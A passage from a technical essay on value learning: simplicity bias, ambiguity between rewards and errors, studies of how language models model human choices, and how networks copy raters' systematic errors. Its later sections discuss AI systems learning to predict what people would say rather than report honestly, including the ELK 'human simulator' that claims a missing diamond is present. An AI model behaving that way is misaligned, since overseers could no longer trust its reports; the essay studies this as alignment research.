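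Still, they are a reason not to treat a transformer's bias as an approximate Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's propositions apply to languages in which a few operations, such as building a reward function out of a policy, take little code. We can't infer from the length of that code whether the operations are also simple for a transformer.

### Tasks where the bias hurts

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, looked for tasks on which a weaker simplicity bias would work better. This bias depends heavily on the *activation function*, the fixed curve that each unit applies to its input. A common choice is the ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. The researchers used an outer training loop to adjust the curve to improve predictions on held-out data, then trained new networks with the learned curve.

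The redrawn curves barely helped with classifying images, and those that started as ReLUs ended up close to a smooth variant that engineers already use. ReLU networks did much worse on the same images when, instead of choosing among ten labels, they had to output the digit as a quantity, so that an image of a seven should produce the number 7. Irregular curves that allow more complicated functions improved their results. On 16 tabular datasets, adjusting the curve closed the usual gap between networks and decision trees. In such data, a small change in an input, like the day of the week, can change the right answer abruptly.

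The bias also encourages *shortcut learning*, in which a network relies on an easy clue that happens to accompany the right answer in training. Teney and colleagues steered networks towards different image features by changing the activation function. They also found networks with equal complexity but different accuracy, so a network's inductive bias favours more than simplicity.

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, extended the method to transformers. On small algorithmic tasks, the redesigned transformers did far better than the standard one, for instance learning addition two to three times faster. Few of these gains carried over to other tasks, where many redesigned transformers did worse than the standard one. On ordinary text, the gains were small but carried over to other text. This suggests that the standard transformer suits language fairly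 well, though not perfectly. The general finding that networks are biased toward simplicity doesn't establish whether separating values from errors is more like modelling language or more like learning an algorithm with sharp exceptions.

### How gradient descent differs from sampling

Suppose someone drew random weights over and over and kept only the networks that fit the training data S. The probability of ending up with function f would then be

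P(f|S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits S, and 0 if it doesn't

where P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. This is Bayesian sampling, and it makes the measured prior directly useful, because training only removes functions and never reorders the ones that remain. Gradient descent works differently, by moving from one random start downhill. Mingard and colleagues nevertheless predicted the main trends in what it found on their seven-bit problem by multiplying the prior by how well functions of each complexity fit the data.

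How far this agreement extends is debated. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives conditions under which gradient descent approximates a Bayesian sampler. Each step must be small and use a small random batch of examples, and the resulting noise must vary only slowly as the weights change. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) points out that without noise, training can get stuck in a local minimum that a true sampler would eventually leave. Mingard finds that the approximation holds for wide networks but breaks down in the most interesting case, when networks learn new internal features.

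The January 2026 post *Deep learning as program synthesis* compares deep learning with an ideal learner that prefers short programs. In the discussion that followed, its author, Furman, thought there was a good chance that a Bayesian account was about 80% of the explanation. His counterexample was a pseudorandom function, which looks like noise but can be computed by a short program. Some settings of the weights encode it, so a Bayesian sampler gives it some probability, but gradient descent would essentially never find it.

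*LLM-ERM* (2025) gives evidence of a similar gap. Its method has a language model propose programs and keeps the one that best fits the data. With 200 examples, this method solved variants of PARITY and primality-testing tasks, while transformers trained by gradient descent still overfitted with 100,000 examples. Gradient descent can therefore fail to find a short program even when there is plenty of data to identify it.

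Goldblum and colleagues put more weight on the network's design than on the optimiser, since networks can generalise well without the noise of small batches, and even without gradients. This disagreement has limited bearing on separating values from errors, because both sides are mostly discussing which function a network ends up computing.

### One function, many splits

Every split of a policy reproduces that policy. If one network computes the dieter's purchases using the intended split and another uses the greedy split, both compute the same function f, so they have the same K(f) and P(f). A bias over functions can make one policy more likely than another, but it can't rank the splits of a single policy.

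The prior probability of the dieter's policy is a sum over all the ways a network can compute it:

P(f) = P(f by the intended split) + P(f by the greedy split) + P(f in other ways)

If one random network in a million computes the policy, nine-tenths of those networks might use the intended split between values and errors, or none might. Mingard and colleagues' experiments recorded only outputs, so they would give the same result in either case.

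Only a bias over internal structure could favour one split, and training does have such biases. *Weight decay*, which is often added to training, penalises the sum of the squared weights. Suppose a network has to multiply its input by 4 using two weights in a row. Weights of 2 and 2 have a penalty of 8, while 4 and 1 have a penalty of 17. Both pairs compute the same function, but weight decay favours the first.

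Mingard gives an example using a simplified network whose structure corresponds exactly to a logical formula. The formula "tempting and in view, or tempting and not in view" means the same as "tempting". Weight decay penalises longer formulas, so it pushes the network towards "tempting".

Such a bias could also come from *volume*, the share of all possible weight settings that lie in a given region. According to the volume hypothesis, as stated in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), differences in volume affect which networks gradient descent finds more than anything except training error. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) describes volume as a consequence of simplicity bias and calls it either circular or ill-defined as a basic explanation. In principle, though, someone could compare the volumes of different structures that compute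 the same function, which measuring P(f) doesn't do.

Such biases might well produce something like tastes, since storing one score per food takes far fewer weights than handling each pair of foods separately. But they probably won't separate tastes from errors because, as with the shortest program, the bonus for cake in view adds the same complexity whether an observer assigns it to the planner or to the reward function.

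Weight decay can even favour a degenerate split. If a designer sets aside part of the network for rewards, but the rest can predict the purchases without it, weight decay shrinks that part's unused weights towards zero. This produces the indifferent split, in which everything has a reward of zero.

### Why behaviour leaves the sign open

For the negated split, which reverses both the rewards and the planner, a network can produce an exact tie. The argument is a derivation, not an experimental finding. Suppose a network describes each option by a list of numbers x and computes its reward as r = Ax. A planner then takes over, and its first step is to compute Br. A and B are tables of weights, and training adjusts both of them to predict the person's choices. The planner's later steps see only

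Br = BAx

Reversing the sign of every weight in A and B changes the reward from r to −r, but the network makes the same predictions because (−B)(−A)x = BAx. The weight penalty also stays the same, because squaring removes the signs. The probability of the starting weights doesn't change either, provided they come from a distribution symmetric around zero, such as the bell curve Mingard and colleagues used.

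Gradient descent preserves this symmetry. The error is the same at (A, B) and (−A, −B), so the slopes at those points are equal and opposite. If two runs start as mirror images and see the same examples in the same order, they remain mirror images after every step. Each run that ends with r has an equally likely counterpart that ends with −r, so training on behaviour alone must produce the two equally often.

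The smallest example has a single number for A and another for B. Let x be 1 for salad and 0 for cake, and suppose that the dieter's advance orders are easiest to predict when BAx is 6 for salad. Training then minimises (AB − 6)². With a step size of 0.05, each step replaces the weights by

A + 0.1(6 − AB)B and B + 0.1(6 − AB)A

| Starting A and B | After one step | After training | Inferred reward for salad |
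|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.8 and 2.4 | 2.2 and 2.7 | 2.2 |
| −1 and −2 | −1.8 and −2.4 | −2.2 and −2.7 | −2.2 |
| 1 and −2 | −0.6 and −1.2 | −2.4 and −2.5 | −2.4 |
| −1 and 2 | 0.6 and 1.2 | 2.4 and 2.5 | 2.4 |

All four networks predict that the dieter orders salad. In two of them, salad has a positive reward and the planner picks high-reward options. In the other two, salad has a negative reward and the planner picks low-reward options, so a helper that maximised the inferred reward would serve cake. More data about the dieter's orders wouldn't change how many networks fall into each group.

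It also does not matter here how closely gradient descent resembles Bayesian sampling. A Bayesian sampler would give each sign a probability of one half and could switch between them during a long run. Gradient descent usually settles on one sign, but which one depends on the random initialization.

The ambiguity is larger if r is a list of numbers, such as one for health and one for pleasure. Rotating the list and undoing the rotation in the planner leaves the predictions, the penalty and the bell curve unchanged. Behaviour therefore doesn't determine which number stands for health, let alone its sign.

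The symmetry may have contributed to the useless rewards in the 2019 gridworld experiment, when the network trained on behaviour without a rational start. It can't fully explain them, because if the sign were random, about half the runs would have given good rewards.

Several things break the tie, and known rewards do so directly. If training also penalises the squared difference between the inferred reward for salad and a known value of 2, the penalty is 0.04 at A = 2.2 and 17.64 at A = −2.2.

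Starting with a rational planner (positive B) also helps, but only if B stays positive during training. In the table, both runs that start at B = 2 end with a positive reward. But a run that starts at A = −2 and B = 1 moves to A = −1.2 and B = −0.6 in one step and ends with a negative reward, because the planner changes sign before the reward does. Holding B fixed until A has adjusted avoids this.

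A one-sided activation also removes the exact mirror image. If a ReLU computes the reward as max(0, Ax), a negative A gives salad a reward of zero instead of a negative one, and the planner can no longer reach a score of 6. But the network may still learn the wrong preference. With separate weights for salad and cake, it could give cake the positive reward and salad zero, and use a planner that avoids high rewards. For a choice between two foods, swapping their weights and reversing the planner is an exact symmetry, so the two solutions would again be equally likely.

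The remaining way to break the tie is to connect the reward to words about wanting. Suppose the network also has to write "likes" when a third quantity, Cr, is positive and "dislikes" when it is negative. Examples in which people say that the dieter likes salad force CA to be positive. Reversing the signs of A, B and C together still changes nothing, so the internal number r has no fixed sign, but a helper can now use the words instead of interpreting r.

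### When the network has to state the motive

If a network must produce statements such as "she wanted salad and gave in to temptation" as well as predict purchases, the intended and greedy splits become different functions, because they predict the same purchases but different statements. The measured simplicity bias can then favour one over the other.

The seven-bit experiment suggests how well a network could separate what a dieter wanted from the dieter's mistakes. Suppose seven yes-or-no facts describe each purchase, including whether the food was tempting, whether it was in view and whether the dieter regretted buying it. People label 64 of the 128 combinations as "wanted it" or "mistake". If they follow a short rule, such as "a mistake if the food was tempting and the dieter regretted it", a network with the usual simplicity bias should do well on the other 64. If they judge case by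 case, with a separate exception for each kind of error, the network can fit all 64 labels and still do little better than guessing on the rest. This is a small version of Armstrong's pessimistic scenario, in which errors don't form a natural group.

The simplest rule is to answer "wanted it" every time, which is the greedy split. A single example labelled "mistake" rules it out, but the bias still favours rules with few exceptions. Mingard and colleagues' strongly biased networks usually learned a function simpler than the target, so a network would probably tend to miss kinds of error that its examples don't cover.

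Simplicity bias can also favour shortcuts. If every mistake in the examples comes with an apology, the rule "an apology means a mistake" fits them perfectly and is simpler than any rule about goals and beliefs. A network that learned this rule would misread people who apologise out of politeness and people who never apologise. Simplicity bias can't correct this, but training examples in which an apology or a mistake occurs without the other would.

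Judgements about motives may also depend on a combination of facts. A dieter who buys cake isn't giving in to temptation if the bakery had run out of salad, unless the dieter didn't know that. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2024) found that transformers trained on natural language first learn interactions among a few pieces of text, and keep learning interactions among many pieces after they have stopped improving on the simpler ones. A partly trained model could therefore associate "cake" and "diet" with temptation well before it takes into account that the salad had run out.

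A network can get the statements right without relying on them when it orders food. If a network that relies on them and one that doesn't would give the same output for every possible input, they compute the same function, and the bias over functions again can't rank them. If their outputs differ somewhere, for instance after a dieter mentions a new weakness for pastries, the network that orders according to its own explanation may well compute the simpler function overall. The bias would then favour that network, but only if the training examples reward orders that serve what the dieter wants rather than orders that copy what the dieter would have bought.

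## How language models interpret people's choices

A record of someone's bets or purchases doesn't include the person's goal, so a language model that reads it has to infer the goal. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested the relation p(R) = π in both directions. In one task, they told five language models what people wanted and asked what they would choose. In the other, they showed the models what people had chosen and asked what they wanted.

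### Predicting bets

The first task used 9,831 choices between two gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. At least 15 people had made each choice. Liu and colleagues compared the models' predictions with people's actual choices and with the rule of always taking the higher *expected value*, which is the sum of the payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. A 60% chance of $10 has an expected value of $6, so someone following the rule would take it over a certain $5.

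When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before answering, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule of choosing the option with the higher expected value, while people's actual choices had a correlation of 0.48 with it. The same table reports squared errors, which for yes-or-no answers equal the share of problems on which two sets of answers differ. Based on these errors, GPT-4o predicted the option with the higher expected value in about 97% of the problems, but most people chose it in only about 74%. The 74% figure assumes that Liu and colleagues counted people's answers by majority, which can be inferred from the numbers.

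Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions were noisier. GPT-4-Turbo's answers best fit a mixture in which the model usually used the probabilities as stated but sometimes ignored them. Reasoning corrected this but did little to improve predictions of real people's choices. GPT-4-Turbo's correlation with those choices rose from 0.60 to 0.64, but its average squared error got slightly worse, probably because it now gave one firm answer to questions on which people were split.

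Part of the result may come from the prompt, which states that the person chooses "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received". A model that follows this wording literally will calculate expected values. Someone who prefers a certain $5 to a 60% chance of $10 may have miscalculated or may dislike risk, which standard economics doesn't consider irrational. But because the prompt defines the goal as money, every such choice counts as an error, and "more rational" in this task means closer to maximising expected money.

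The models' picture of people also changes with the description. In a follow-up, Liu and colleagues gave the imagined person various ages and genders, and GPT-4o's correlation with expected value stayed at 0.96 or 0.97. When they asked it to predict a monkey instead, the figure fell to 0.87, and the predictions matched real *human* choices better, with a correlation of 0.63 instead of about 0.54. GPT-4o could evidently produce less calculating choices, but didn't do so when the prompt described a person. (One appendix table gives 0.54 instead of 0.94 for the main comparison with expected value. Its first entries are identical to those in the next table, which concerns human choices, so this looks like a copying error.)

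### Inferring preferences from bags of candy

The second task comes from *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017). Participants saw 47 choices. In each, someone had taken one bag of candy from a selection of one to five bags. Participants ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested that the person liked a particular candy, such as the red one. In a second version, electric shocks replaced the candies, and participants judged how well the person tolerated a particular shock.

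Suppose that each candy is worth either 1 or 2 to the person, that 1 has a probability of 60% and 2 has 40%, and that the person chooses according to the noisy rationality formula. The person takes a red candy instead of a blue one. Averaging over what the blue one might be worth, they would do this with probability 0.64 if red is worth 2 and 0.41 if it is worth 1. Bayes' rule then gives

P(red is worth 2) = (0.4 × 0.64) / (0.4 × 0.64 + 0.6 × 0.41) = 0.51

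One choice raised the probability from 40% to 51%. If the person had also turned down a green candy, it would have risen to 56%. If both bags had contained a red candy, it would have stayed at 40%, because the person would have got a red candy either way. Participants put these three cases in the same order. Across all the candy choices, calculations like these had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the participants' average ranking.

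Since GPT-4-Turbo couldn't produce a valid ranking of 47 choices at once, Liu and colleagues had the models compare the choices in 1,081 pairs. They shuffled the colours and the order of the bags so that a model couldn't benefit from having read the original experiment. GPT-4o's ranking correlated with people's at 0.97 for candies and 0.87 for shocks when it reasoned step by step, and at 0.65 and 0.51 when it didn't. Llama-3-8B, the smallest model, reached 0.66 for candies even with reasoning. A typical participant's ranking correlated with the group average at 0.90, but comparing this with GPT-4o's score favours the model because its score combines 43 runs.

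This is good evidence that the larger models share with people the basic normative assumption that people tend to choose what they like. A model that had learned the negated split would have ranked the choices in roughly the reverse order.

It is much weaker evidence about errors. An observer who knows nothing about how much the person values the candies or what the person believes about them cannot identify any of the 47 choices as a mistake. The ranking also barely reflects how rational the observer thinks people are. Lowering the rationality parameter β from 1 to 0.5 changes the probabilities of 51% and 56% to 46% and 48%, but their order stays the same.

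Liu and colleagues conclude that the models consistently assume people are more rational than they are, and that people make the same assumption when they interpret others. But the two tasks use different standards. The betting task compares the models with a perfect calculator, while the formula that fits the candy rankings already allows for noise. Jern and colleagues report that participants in their third experiment did not expect other people to be perfect maximisers. The candy task shows that people and models both treat choices as evidence of what someone wants, but not that they overestimate human rationality to the same degree.

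### Agreement with observers and accuracy about the person

A model could match human observers perfectly and still be wrong about what a person wants. Suppose a woman takes a guaranteed $60 over an 80% chance of $100 because she misread 80% as 50%. An observer who assumes she understood the odds will conclude that she strongly dislikes risk. If most observers make this mistake, a model that matches them will make it too, and an assistant that relies on the model will keep steering her towards safe options she doesn't want.

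Liu and colleagues propose separate models, one to match what people expect of each other and one to match what people do. Neither would be enough for this woman's assistant. It has to infer that she would take the gamble if she read the odds correctly, and considered judgements of this sort define the intended split between values and errors. Students' quick rankings are evidence about such judgements, but the students might revise their rankings if they learned how often others misread odds.

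Liu and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Faro and Rottenstreich, which found that people expect others to be closer to neutral about risk than those others really are. The models' errors in the betting task may therefore partly reproduce an error that people make. Liu and colleagues did not collect people's predictions about other people's bets, so we can't tell whether the models exaggerate this error.

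The study also does not show what causes the match with human judgements. All five models are transformers trained on large amounts of text and then tuned further, and no comparison varies only the architecture, the training text or the tuning. Liu and colleagues suggest that editing removes fallacies from published writing, which makes people's thinking look better than it is. They also suggest that people who rate a model's answers may reward what they expect of a person instead of what a person would do. Both explanations are plausible, but they tested neither. Step-by-step reasoning may be another factor, since it raised GPT-4o's agreement with people from 0.65 to 0.97 without changing the network's weights.

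### Models trained on people's choices

Transformers seem able to represent how people depart from expected value, despite the poor predictions in the betting task. Liu and colleagues report that earlier researchers had predicted people's choices in the same collection of bets well with simple machine learning models, and that Binz and Schulz did about as well in 2023 by *fine-tuning* a language model (continuing its training) on that data. Binz and colleagues later used this approach to build Centaur, a model that covers a much wider range of psychology experiments. The overestimate of human rationality therefore seems to depend on what a model has learned, and enough examples of real choices can correct it.

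Better prediction of errors could improve inferences about wants if the model also learned how choices depend on wants. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) shows how such a predictor might be used to infer wants. A simulated agent walks towards one of several restaurants, some of which may be closed. A language model in effect serves as the planner, estimating how likely each move would be if the agent had certain preferences. The program then uses these estimates to infer the agent's preferences.

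Suppose 70 out of 100 people take a guaranteed $5 over a 60% chance of $10. A program whose planner maximises expected money will infer that all 70 dislike risk. A program whose planner comes from a fine-tuned model might learn that people who only want money choose the $5 about 70% of the time, and so infer almost nothing about the 70 people's attitude to risk.

But the fine-tuned model can learn this only if someone first establishes that those people wanted only money. Known rewards served the same purpose in Shah and colleagues' experiment. Fine-tuning on choices alone makes the model better at predicting what people will choose, but it doesn't determine which parts of their behavior reflect their values and which reflect errors.

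### Guessing what other players will guess

An experiment with a game also suggests that language models overestimate people. In "guess the number", each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to some fraction of the average, such as half, wins. If the others average 50, the best guess is about 25. If the others also work this out and guess 25, the best guess is about 12.5, and repeating this reasoning indefinitely leads to 0. Real players stop after a few steps, so doing well depends on judging how far the others will reason.

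Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, had five language models play 16 versions of the game that earlier researchers had run with people. Each model played each version 50 times and received a description of its opponents, such as first-year economics students or the audience of a game theory conference. Four of the five models usually guessed lower than people had. Alekseenko and colleagues concluded that language models tend to consider their opponents more sophisticated than human players do.

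A lower guess isn't necessarily worse, though. The winning guess is the target fraction times the human average, ignoring the small effect of the model's own number. If people average 27 and the target is half the average, the winning guess is about 13.5. The table compares three models' average guesses with the winning guess.

| Opponents | Fraction | Human average | Winning guess | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
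|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 1/2 | 27.1 | 13.5 | 16.9 | 10.3 | 13.4 |
| Undergraduates | 2/3 | 36.7 | 24.5 | 21.2 | 17.8 | 9.8 |
| First-year economics students | 2/3 | 29.3 | 19.5 | 23.7 | 22.8 | 13.5 |
| Game theory audience | 2/3 | 19.0 | 12.7 | 5.9 | 7.4 | 2.7 |

All twelve model averages are below the human average. Eight are clearly below the winning guess, which suggests that the model overestimated its opponents. Three are above the winning guess, and one almost matches it. The models overestimated the game theorists most consistently. Against students, GPT-4o was always closer to the winning guess than the average student was.

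The right comparison depends on what the models were doing. In the prompt, the model is asked for a winning number but also told that it has the same skills and intelligence as its opponents. If it was imitating a student, its guesses should match the students' guesses, and all twelve numbers are too low. If it was trying to beat the students, most of the evidence that it overestimated them no longer holds. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these interpretations.

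These figures come from the preprint, which tested models released in 2024. The study later appeared in the *Journal of Economic Behavior and Organization*. According to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*, the published version included Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick and found that models often "played too cleverly" to predict real people.

The models didn't always reason well, however. With two players and a fraction of two-thirds, the lower number always wins, so a guess of 0 can't lose, but GPT-4o guessed 24 on average against a first-year student. Llama-3.1-8B guessed higher than people did in most of the games. Lu (2025), in *Game-theory behaviour of large language models*, found that model-based players reasoned less deeply than human subjects, at most about one step beyond a player who ignores everyone else. Guesses also varied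 greatly with the description of the opponents. When the target was half the average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet guessed 3 against people with high scores on a test of careful thinking and 27 against people with low scores. The general claim that language models assume people are rational is too simple to fit these results.

More recent models can also make similar choices to people, but for different reasons. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choose between standard and premium products. When the prompt described the purchase as a treat or an upgrade, every model chose the premium product more often, as people do. The researchers explain people's choices with the theory that such descriptions make them care more about quality and less about price. They could test this in ten of the models, and found both changes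 in only 26% of the combinations of model and description, close to the 25% expected if concern for quality and concern for price had each risen or fallen at random.

### Learning one customer's preferences

An assistant usually has to learn what a particular person wants. In *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?*, Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini and Claude on simulated customers who divide a budget between two investments. A coin flip decides which one pays out. The models received up to 125 of a customer's past choices and then recommended how to divide the budget at 25 new sets of prices.

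Two numbers describe what each customer wants. One is ordinary risk aversion, or how much less extra money matters to someone as they get richer. The other is *disappointment aversion* (d). The customer gives the better outcome of the coin flip a weight of 1/(2 + d) and the worse outcome the rest. The weights are equal when d = 0, but the better outcome gets only 34% when d = 0.9.

For a fairly typical customer, GPT-5's recommendations came within about 5% of the ideal after five past choices, and 125 choices didn't improve them. Kim and colleagues worked out which preferences the recommendations would suit. GPT-5 had learned risk aversion reasonably well, but the implied value of d, disappointment aversion, stayed near zero. Claude learned both traits for most customers, while Gemini improved mainly for customers with strong disappointment aversion. Three standard statistical methods also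 learned both traits from the same data, so the choices contained enough information to learn them.

When GPT-5 had no past choices to learn from, it recommended whatever maximised the expected return, much as GPT-4o had predicted that people would maximise expected money. The three language models then drew different conclusions from the same choices. Their inductive biases therefore differ, at least in the broad sense that includes everything they learned before the test, but the experiment can't show whether the models' design, training text or later tuning caused the difference.

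The simulated customers never make mistakes, because Kim and colleagues treat disappointment aversion as part of what the customer wants. The same formula could describe a customer who mistakenly treats a fair coin as if the better outcome had only a 34% chance. This customer would make the same choices, but good advice would ignore the disappointment aversion parameter, d, instead of respecting it.

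Kim and colleagues suggest that firms could also use their test with customers whose behaviour is systematically biased, by checking whether the recommendations are consistent with each customer's observed choices. Used this way, the test would reward the greedy split, and an assistant that bought cake for the dieter at the bakery window would get a perfect score.

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) estimate preferences and errors together, but in language models rather than people. They instruct each language model to play a character with certain priorities, such as its own payoff or the environment, in three games where these priorities conflict. Their statistical model allows for short-sighted planning, a habit of repeating earlier moves, and random lapses. This model predicted new choices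 better than a version that assumed optimal planning, and the inferred priorities broadly matched the instructions.

Researchers can check the inferred preferences against the instructions, an independent check that records of human choices usually don't allow. The check is imperfect because a model told to care about the environment may not act as if it does. When the inferred preferences differ from the instructions, either the inference has failed or the model hasn't followed its instructions, and the choices alone don't show which.

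## Whether networks trained on flawed human judgments learn the errors

Developers can also ask people for their judgements directly, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback, instead of inferring them from choices. Raters compare answers by a standard, such as accuracy, but sometimes they mark the wrong answer as better. A network trained on their labels may learn only the standard they meant to apply, or it may also learn their mistakes.

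### The cost of encoding an error

Suppose raters label 1,000 pairs of answers and get 200 wrong. Recording which labels are wrong takes about

1,000 × (−0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 log₂ 0.8) ≈ 722 bits

If the errors are random, no short rule can describe them. A network could memorise all 200, but that wouldn't help it predict the next label. A learner that prefers simple explanations will therefore keep the intended standard and treat the errors as noise.

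Now suppose that all 200 errors occur because raters pick the longer answer whenever it is more than twice as long as the other. If this rule takes 30 bits to write down, a learner that adopts it saves about 690 bits, so the same preference for simplicity now favours learning the error. The rule starts to save bits after 42 labels, and the saving grows with every further label. Collecting more labels from the same raters therefore helps a learner ignore random errors but makes systematic errors harder to ignore.

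Many real errors probably fall in between. Suppose raters are wrong 30% of the time when the worse answer is longer and 10% of the time otherwise, and the two cases are equally common. The overall error rate is still 20%, but taking answer length into account reduces the encoding to 675 bits, which saves about 17 bits overall after adding the bits needed to state the rule. Raters still usually pick the better answer in both cases, so a network that outputs only the more likely label would look unbiased even if it had learned their bias toward longer answers. The bias would show if the network output a probability or a score, as reward models do.

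These sums use description length, which only roughly matches the simplicity bias measured in networks. Whether a real network learns the errors depends on how easily it can learn the pattern in them.

### Honest answers and predicted answers

Christiano examined the same problem in 2021, in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. He imagined training an AI to do a task, such as making money, and to answer questions about the world. The training examples are questions that people can answer reliably. He hoped the AI would learn the *intended policy*, which is to report honestly what its own model of the world contains. If it bought a stock because it expected a merger, for example, it would mention the merger when asked. But it might learn an *instrumental policy*, which gives whatever answer scores well in training, for instance by predicting what a person would say.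 Both policies give the same answers wherever people are right, so they score equally well on the training questions.

Christiano hoped that an AI might naturally learn to answer honestly, if there is a simple way to translate its model of the world into language. He also gave two reasons for doubt, one about the data and one about inductive bias. First, if the training answers contain predictable errors, an AI that predicts what people would say will fit those answers better than an honest one. Second, if the AI already has to predict people for its other task, it can reuse that ability, whereas honest answering may require new machinery for the translation.

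With enough data, predictable errors in the labels can outweigh any fixed bias toward honesty. Suppose honest answering is 1,000 bits simpler than predicting what people will say, a strong bias toward honesty. If 20% of the labels are wrong in a fully predictable way, predicting people saves 0.722 bits per label and becomes the favored policy after about 1,400 labels. If the labels contain no errors, the choice between the two policies depends only on the inductive bias.

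Training on error-free answers can still reward an AI for predicting people. In the discussion of the post, one participant pointed out that a correct answer can be worded in many ways, and that an AI has to understand how people think to guess which wording they would use. The person who replied suggested that training should not reward imitation at all and should only penalise an answer that is unambiguously worse than another, but expected this to have many problems too.

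Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* distinguishes a *direct translator*, which reports what is actually there, from a *human simulator*, which reports what a person would believe. In its example, the predicted camera picture shows a diamond on its pedestal in two cases, but in one of them the diamond is gone. The human simulator answers that the diamond is there in both cases, because a person looking at the picture would think so. The direct translator gives a different answer in each case. One proposed remedy is to reward answers that are harder to predict, since honest answers depend on facts that the picture leaves out. But an AI could also make its answers harder to predict by varying them arbitrarily.

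Another possibility lies between these two. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* describes an idealised human who sees only what the real person sees but draws the correct conclusions from it. An AI that predicted this idealised human's answers would avoid the real person's mistakes in reasoning but would still be wrong about the diamond. Its answers would be closer to the considered judgements that define the intended split between values and errors.

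### Strong models trained by weak ones

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested how far a network can do better than the labels it learns from. They used models from the GPT-4 family, which differed in pretraining compute by a factor of up to ten million. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those flawed labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels. Their measure is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

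PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Here "student" is the accuracy of the large model trained on flawed labels, and "ceiling" is its accuracy when trained on correct ones. A PGR of 0 means the large model was no more accurate than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it was as accurate as it would have been with correct labels. In one image experiment, the supervisor's accuracy was 56.6%, the student accuracy was 64.2% and the ceiling was 74.9%, so the PGR was 7.6 / 18.3, or about 42%.

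| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps in size | Training a series of models of increasing size |
| Reward modelling for ChatGPT | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training on the conversations without their ratings |

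The reward for confidence had the largest effect. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%.

Reward modelling is the task closest to learning what people want, and the student models did worst on it. But the "correct" labels for this task were the preferences of human raters. A student that avoided the raters' errors would score lower, so even a perfect performance gap recovered (PGR) would only mean that the student agreed with the raters, including when they were wrong.

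In the image experiment, Burns and colleagues trained a simple classifier on top of each of two students that had learned from unlabeled pictures alone. One student was a transformer and the other an older convolutional design, and both clearly outperformed their supervisor. A student can therefore improve on flawed labels without having read how people explain their mistakes. It does need to have already learned useful features, and this experiment doesn't show how much those features depended on the network's design and how much on the pictures.

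### Which errors the students copied

The students copied some of their supervisor's errors, since they agreed with it more often than it was right. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the student fitted the flawed labels more closely. On the language datasets, stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

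Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, although they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that a large model may have difficulty fitting a smaller model's errors, at least with limited training data. Human errors may be easier to copy, because pretraining on human text has already given the model extensive training in predicting people. The researchers consider this a major difference between their experiment and the case of humans supervising superhuman models.

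They therefore constructed errors that were easier or harder to learn. In one test, the supervisor was a classifier that used only some of the student's internal features, so the student could reproduce its mistakes exactly. The student was barely more accurate than the supervisor. When they replaced those mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels. Finally, they added random errors to the labels of a supervisor with learnable mistakes. The student was about as accurate as the supervisor had been without the random errors. It had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as the calculation in bits predicts.

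Fine-tuning whole models gave similar results. One version of the experiment flipped the labels of the longest examples, and another flipped labels at random at the same error rate. The students quickly learned the errors that depended on length, but with random errors their accuracy often improved throughout training.

In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues added a sentence to each question stating the supervisor's answer as an opinion, then asked the student what it thought. The student could match every label by repeating the opinion. Average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2%. With the reward for confidence, it fell from around 80% to 4.6%, although results varied widely between datasets. Transformers pretrained on text have no general resistance to learning errors, and an error that is easy enough to learn can cancel almost all the benefit of what they already know.

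### Systematic errors in later work

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, explain mathematically why equally accurate supervisors can produce very different students. They write each supervisor's label as g = f + e, where f is the intended answer and e is the error. In their main case, the student can represent only some patterns, and it learns the part of g that fits them. Its expected squared error is then

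R = A + ‖e∥‖²

where A is the error it would make even with perfect labels, and e∥ is the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent. It filters out the rest. In one pair of examples, the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other.

A student's knowledge can therefore hurt as well as help. A network can learn a preference for long answers only if it can represent an answer's length. A language model can easily represent length, politeness and agreement with the reader, so it can learn a rater's bias toward any of them. The formula holds only for students that respond linearly to their labels, which excludes ordinary fine-tuning of a whole transformer, but it fits Burns and colleagues' constructed errors well.

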